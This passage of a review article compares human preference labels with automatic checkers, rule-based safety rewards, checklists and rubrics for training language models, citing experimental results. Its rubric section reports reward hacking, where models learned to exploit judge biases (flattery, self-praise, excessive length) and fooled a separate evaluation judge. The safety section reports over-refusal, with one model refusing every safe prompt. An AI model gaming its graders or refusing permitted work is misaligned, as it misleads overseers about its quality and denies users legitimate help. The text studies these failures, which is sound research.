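| Examples, then factuality pairs | 17.1 | 2.0 | 89.5% | 78.3% |
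| Llama-2-Chat, then factuality pairs | 19.9 | 4.1 | 83.1% | 68.2% |

The model trained on factuality pairs made less than a third as many wrong claims about people as Llama-2-Chat did. But it had an advantage, because it was trained on biographies and medical questions like those in the test, while Meta trained Llama-2-Chat for general conversation.

Because the same checker supplied the training pairs and the final scores, Tian and colleagues also hired people to check answers from a Llama-1 model before and after factuality training. By the human count, the share of correct claims rose from 58.2% to 84.6% for biographies and from 66.2% to 83.8% for medical answers. The gain measured by the checker was similar for biographies but about 50% larger than the human count showed for medicine. Most of the improvement was real, which supports the premise that a checker can stay accurate under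 training, at least for one round of DPO, though reinforcement learning creates many more opportunities for a model to exploit a checker's faults.

GPT-4 rated the model trained on the factuality pairs as less conversational than the version trained only on examples in 77.5% of 40 comparisons for Llama-1 and 65.6% of 32 for Llama-2. Some biographies gave accurate facts out of chronological order. Adding the factuality pairs to Llama-2-Chat may be a compromise, since it removed more than a third of the model's wrong claims about people without reducing the number of correct ones (last row of the table). The checker's labels improved factuality, which the human labels had not done, but they didn't teach the model to write pleasantly.

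### Written rules and human safety ratings

A company can write down when its model should refuse a request and how, so safety is a promising area for rules. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, divided an example of such a policy from OpenAI into yes-or-no statements, such as "the response contains a short apology" and "the response criticises the user". A language model estimates the probability that each statement is true of a response. The training reward is:

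total reward = preference score + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

Each φ is a feature based on these probabilities and each w is its weight. The preference score comes from a reward model that OpenAI trained on human judgements of helpfulness. To set the weights, Mu and colleagues took each prompt and generated four responses with a known order of quality. For a request that the model should refuse, these were an ideal refusal, two flawed refusals and a response with the forbidden content. The fitting program adjusts the weights so that, as far as possible, each better response scores at least one point higher than each worse one.

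For comparison, OpenAI trained another model on ratings from experienced annotators, who scored four responses to each safety prompt from 1 to 7. Researchers then judged the final models' responses without knowing which model had written them. The test had 283 prompts that deserved an answer and 70 that deserved a refusal. F1 combines the two percentages.

| Safety training | Free of unsafe content | No needless refusal | F1 |
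|---|---|---|---|
| None (helpfulness labels only) | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Human safety ratings | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Rules | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The rules gave the best balance, but F1 weights dangerous answers and unnecessary refusals equally. On 790 unsafe prompts from real conversations, an automatic grader found unsafe content in about 4% of responses from the model trained with rules and 0.2% from the one trained with human ratings. A developer who cares mostly about avoiding dangerous answers could reasonably choose the human ratings. The model trained with rules also scored only 1.3 F1 points higher than the one with no safety training, with standard errors of 0.7 and 0.8.

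Some of the needless refusals came from how OpenAI had collected the ratings. The first model trained on them refused every safe prompt in the evaluation. Only a third of the safe prompts had a refusal among their bad examples, so the reward model hadn't learned that refusing a harmless request is wrong. Mu and colleagues inserted refusals into the data by hand to fix this, but the retrained model still refused too often. In another experiment, some annotators favoured responses that gave users at risk of self-harm a US hotline number, which is no help in other countries. Fixing labels can mean collecting them again, whereas researchers can fix a rule by editing a grading prompt.

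The rules needed human labels for only 518 responses, compared with more than 20,000 ratings for the human baseline. These counts overstate the reduction in human work, because a person had to judge each of the 518 responses on every relevant statement, and researchers had to write the policy, the statements and the grading prompts. The grader also had to be large, since its accuracy on the hand-labelled set was 43.8% with the smallest model and 93.6% with the largest.

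Mu and colleagues kept the preference model. When they removed its score on safety prompts, needless refusals increased slightly. They expect rules to be harder to write for subjective tasks such as writing a good essay, and suggest combining the two methods there, for example by using rules to forbid slang and preference labels to teach coherence.

### Adding checks to a reward model

*Agentic Reward Modeling* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025), from the group that later developed VerIF, applies a similar combination to general instructions. It adds the score from ArmoRM, an existing reward model with 8 billion parameters, to the results of two checks. One check finds the factual differences between two responses and investigates only those, which saves searches. The other has a language model write Python code to test constraints such as length. A third component chooses which checks to run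 based on the instruction.

In the hard pairs of RM-Bench, a test of reward models, the wrong response has the more polished style. ArmoRM chose the correct response in only 34.6% of these pairs, below the 50% expected by chance. Adding the two checks, run by GPT-4o mini, raised accuracy to 60.2%. Averaging in GPT-4o mini's own scores instead helped much less, giving 55.4% accuracy across normal and hard pairs together, compared with 73.1% with the checks.

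By default, the factuality check took its evidence from GPT-4o mini's memory, so the "verifiable" part of this reward relied partly on a language model's output. Using Google instead lowered average accuracy over three benchmarks from 72.5% to 70.3%, perhaps because the search results contained irrelevant material.

Peng and colleagues also used the combined reward, with smaller open models running the checks, to choose DPO pairs for a 7-billion-parameter model. Pairs chosen by ArmoRM alone lowered the model's score on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, from 54.8 to 51.6, while pairs chosen by the combined reward raised it to 55.3. IFEval rose from 43.3 to 52.7 with ArmoRM and to 58.2 with the combined reward. Scores on MT-Bench, in which a language model grades conversation, were almost equal, at 6.0 and 6.1. In this experiment, adding the checks improved factual accuracy and instruction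 following, which they measure, without visibly making conversation worse.

### Checklists and reward models

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) tests checklists as a replacement for a reward model. For each of 130,000 requests from real users, smaller models wrote responses of varying quality, and Qwen2.5-72B listed the ways such responses could fail and turned them into yes-or-no questions, each with a weight from 0 to 100. The same model scored each new response 25 times on each question, and these scores were averaged. If a program could check the answer exactly, such as whether a text contains three commas, a generated program also gave a score of 0 or 100, which was averaged with the model's score.

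The developers used the weighted totals to choose DPO pairs for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They also trained other versions on pairs chosen by two existing reward models and by the same judge without a checklist. FollowBench and InFoBench test requests with several requirements. Arena-Hard, like AlpacaEval, compares answers to general requests.

| Source of the DPO pairs | IFEval (strict) | FollowBench | InFoBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
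|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 72.5 | 71.4 | 78.1 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| ArmoRM | 70.2 | 70.4 | 83.5 | 50.8 | 37.6 |
| Skywork reward model | 68.0 | 69.5 | 82.0 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
| Judge without a checklist | 68.9 | 70.3 | 76.1 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| Checklist | 72.6 | 75.3 | 84.1 | 54.6 | 36.2 |

The checklist was the only method that didn't lower the score on any benchmark, although it left the strict IFEval score almost unchanged. It beat the same judge without a checklist on every benchmark, so the written questions helped. But training with the Skywork reward model gave a much higher score on AlpacaEval. Adjusting for answer length halves this lead, to 41.5 against 37.1, but the remaining gap suggests that the reward model captured something about good general answers that the checklists did not.

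The checklist was also worse at predicting which of two responses a preference benchmark marks as better. On safety questions, it was right 71.4% of the time, compared with 93.0% for Skywork. Its developers say it isn't meant to replace safety training. A grader can therefore agree less with recorded preferences and still train a model that follows instructions better.

In early experiments, the trained model sometimes wrote an overview of the response instead of the response itself. The developers added a requirement to every checklist that the response address the request directly, without excessive or off-topic information, and in a suitable tone. This requirement is close to the general judgement of quality that a preference label records. Even without annotators, scoring took about four days on eight Nvidia H100 chips.

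These comparisons are weaker evidence about human labels than they may seem. Of the four studies, only those by Tian and colleagues and Mu and colleagues compared automatic labels with a model trained directly on human ones. The checklist study used ready-made reward models and collected no new human labels for its prompts. Peng and colleagues also trained on the original labels of UltraFeedback, a common preference dataset, but GPT-4 produced those labels.

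### Factual errors after training on checkable tasks

Training a model with a perfect mathematics checker could still make it worse at something else. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, with earlier models from the same developers on six benchmarks of long factual answers. Both reasoning models had been trained with large-scale reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. The comparison used a win rate, the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the reasoning model's answer.

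| Model | Factual precision | Supported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 55.0% | 30.7 | |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 44.7% | 27.0 | 55.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 51.4% | 21.9 | |
| QwQ-32B | 38.3% | 27.3 | 68.0% |

Both reasoning models, QwQ and R1, were less precise on every benchmark. QwQ gave more correct facts per answer, but R1 gave fewer. GPT-4o still preferred the less factual answers overall, so its preference labels would not have revealed the lower factuality.

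Chen, Kulikov and colleagues suspect that training focused on mathematics and code while neglecting factuality. The form of the reward may also contribute. If a checker compares a final answer with a reference, a wrong guess and "I don't know" both earn 0, so guessing can raise the reward but never lower it.

Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, also found that R1 did worse than V3 on three other benchmarks. On TruthfulQA, which asks questions that invite popular misconceptions, 45.2% of R1's answers were truthful, compared with 53.0% of V3's. But reasoning training doesn't always make a model less factual, since OpenAI's o1 did better than GPT-4o on all three benchmarks, scoring 62.4% to GPT-4o's 59.0% on TruthfulQA.

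It is also uncertain how much of the damage came from checker rewards. Several of the worst models in Li and Ng's comparison were trained to imitate R1's responses and received no checker reward themselves. One of them scored 11.6% on a task with two possible answers, where guessing would give about 50%. Many of its responses may have contained no readable verdict, in which case the score is a poor measure of its knowledge.

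Li and Ng's theoretical explanation is that, when correct answers are rare, a reward of 0 or 1 gives an erratic signal, the model has to keep its answers varied to find a correct one, and a model that is confidently wrong gets no signal. This better explains why errors might survive training than why they would increase.

Li and Ng also check facts during training, using a program that compares each sentence of the model's reasoning with supplied evidence. Training makes a sentence less likely if it contradicts the evidence, even when the final answer is correct, and more likely if the evidence supports it, even when the answer is wrong. They trained Qwen2.5-7B this way on 8,000 mathematics problems and 2,000 factual questions. Its TruthfulQA score rose from 38.2% to 58.4%, and its MATH-500 score from 35.7% to 75.5%. On MATH-500 and a benchmark of factual judgement, it did better than a model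 trained on the same questions with a reward for the final answer alone.

A faulty checker can do wider damage. Gupta and Joshi report that training with uncorrected checker errors cut Llama-3.2-3B's score on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, from 73.9 to 43.9.

The reasoning models in these comparisons date from 2024 and early 2025. Later training recipes, such as the one in *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, also cover search, safety and chat, so newer models may not have the same weakness. Any quality that the developer neither rewards nor measures could still suffer.

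### Rubrics for open-ended work

Rubrics are the main attempt to extend checkers to work without a definite right answer. An LLM judge decides whether a response meets each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

reward = (w₁c₁ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + … + wₖ)

A response scores 1 on each criterion it meets and 0 on each it doesn't. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) presents ordinary reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) as the special case with a single criterion, such as matching the reference answer.

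Suppose a patient asks whether ibuprofen is safe with blood pressure tablets. A rubric gives 5 points for a warning that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure, 3 for suggesting a pharmacist and 2 for plain language. A response that gives the warning in plain language but doesn't mention a pharmacist scores 7 out of 10. Another response meets all three criteria but also suggests stopping the tablets for a week, and it scores 10 because no criterion covers dangerous additions. A judge that applied the rubric more accurately would give the same scores, but most people comparing the two responses would choose the first.

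*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* gives evidence of both kinds of failure. Gupta and Joshi report that when a weak judge was used for medical training, the share of newly credited criteria that the response didn't meet grew from 39% to 65%. There was no such growth with a strong judge. But when frontier models compared the medical model trained with the strong judge to the original, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts using the rubric, and the original on 78.4% when judging overall quality without it. In science, the trained model won only 37.6% of the comparisons without a rubric.

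The judges in these comparisons were language models, so people might have disagreed with them. But similar judges switched their preference when the rubric was removed, which suggests that the problem was missing criteria more than misread ones. Incomplete rubrics don't always do this much harm. In an experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, incomplete rubrics lowered scores only gradually, whereas reversing the rubrics' criteria cut the score from 23.4 to 2.9.

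Models can also exploit the judge. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists flattery, self-praise and excessive length among the common exploits. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers planted eight biases in a judge, and models in training learned to exploit six of them within 68 to 478 steps. In another, a model trained against a reasoning judge also fooled the separate judge meant to measure its true quality, and won 89.6% of comparisons on a creative writing benchmark. When the evaluator shares the training judge's weaknesses, human readers may be the only way to detect the exploits.

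*Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes randomly leaving out some criteria at each training step. All responses to a prompt are scored on the same shortened rubric, so the comparison stays fair, but a fixed template that satisfies the full list becomes less useful. Dropout can't add criteria missing from the original rubric, though better source material can help fill those gaps. Gupta and Joshi report that models trained with rubrics based on reference answers scored 35.9 on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, compared with 32.0 when the rubrics were written without reference answers.

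### What human labels are worth

Unlike a rule, test or checklist, an annotator who compares two responses can react to faults nobody listed beforehand, such as a dangerous suggestion, a patronising tone or a missed point. This is the main reason to keep preference labels for open-ended work.

Human preference labels are much less useful for facts. Tamo and colleagues cite earlier work showing that human feedback often rewards plausible text over verifiable text. An annotator who reads two fluent biographies may not know which dates are wrong. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026) therefore extends DPO with yes-or-no factuality labels to correct cases where the preferred response is not the factual one.

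People can check facts properly, but this is a different job from giving ordinary preference labels, and it costs more. At Min and colleagues' price of $4 per biography, fact-checking the 2,960 training biographies in Tian and colleagues' study would have cost nearly $12,000. An ordinary preference label doesn't include the roughly nine minutes of fact-checking that each biography takes. Whether human labels are worth their price therefore depends on the property being judged. A checker can verify far more factual claims for the same money, but there may be nothing suitable to check tone or tact against.

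Disagreement also complicates the comparison. Mu and colleagues had both people and a program decide which prompts the model should answer. People agreed with the program on 85% of the prompts it marked as safe to answer. Some of the rest may be mistakes, but others are borderline cases on which reasonable people differ. A written rule settles such cases the same way every time, and anyone can read and dispute it, but the decisions remain just as contestable.

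### How much human work remains

Developers have also tried training without reference answers. In one method, the model answers a problem many times and is rewarded for responses that match its most common answer. Gupta and Joshi report that at the start of one experiment, only 37% of these majority answers were correct, but 92% of the rewards were correct because wrong responses usually differed from a wrong majority answer and so rightly received no reward.

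The method raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on AIME 2024 from 12.9 to 40.2, although that model's training data may have included the problems. In another study, all the self-generated rewards eventually caused a collapse on larger training sets, after roughly 1,000 steps in even the most stable settings. In one run, the accuracy of the rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps while the rewards kept rising. Outside labels for 20% of the problems prevented a collapse if the developers chose those problems carefully, but not if they chose them at random.

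The published recipes from DeepSeek and NVIDIA still combine checker rewards with preference models, either in separate stages or at the same time. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, cites a study in which using exact checks for problems with definite answers and rubrics for open-ended questions worked better than using either alone.

Another language model can also supply preference labels, far more cheaply than a person can. If human comparisons become rarer in training, model judgements may replace more of them than checkers do.
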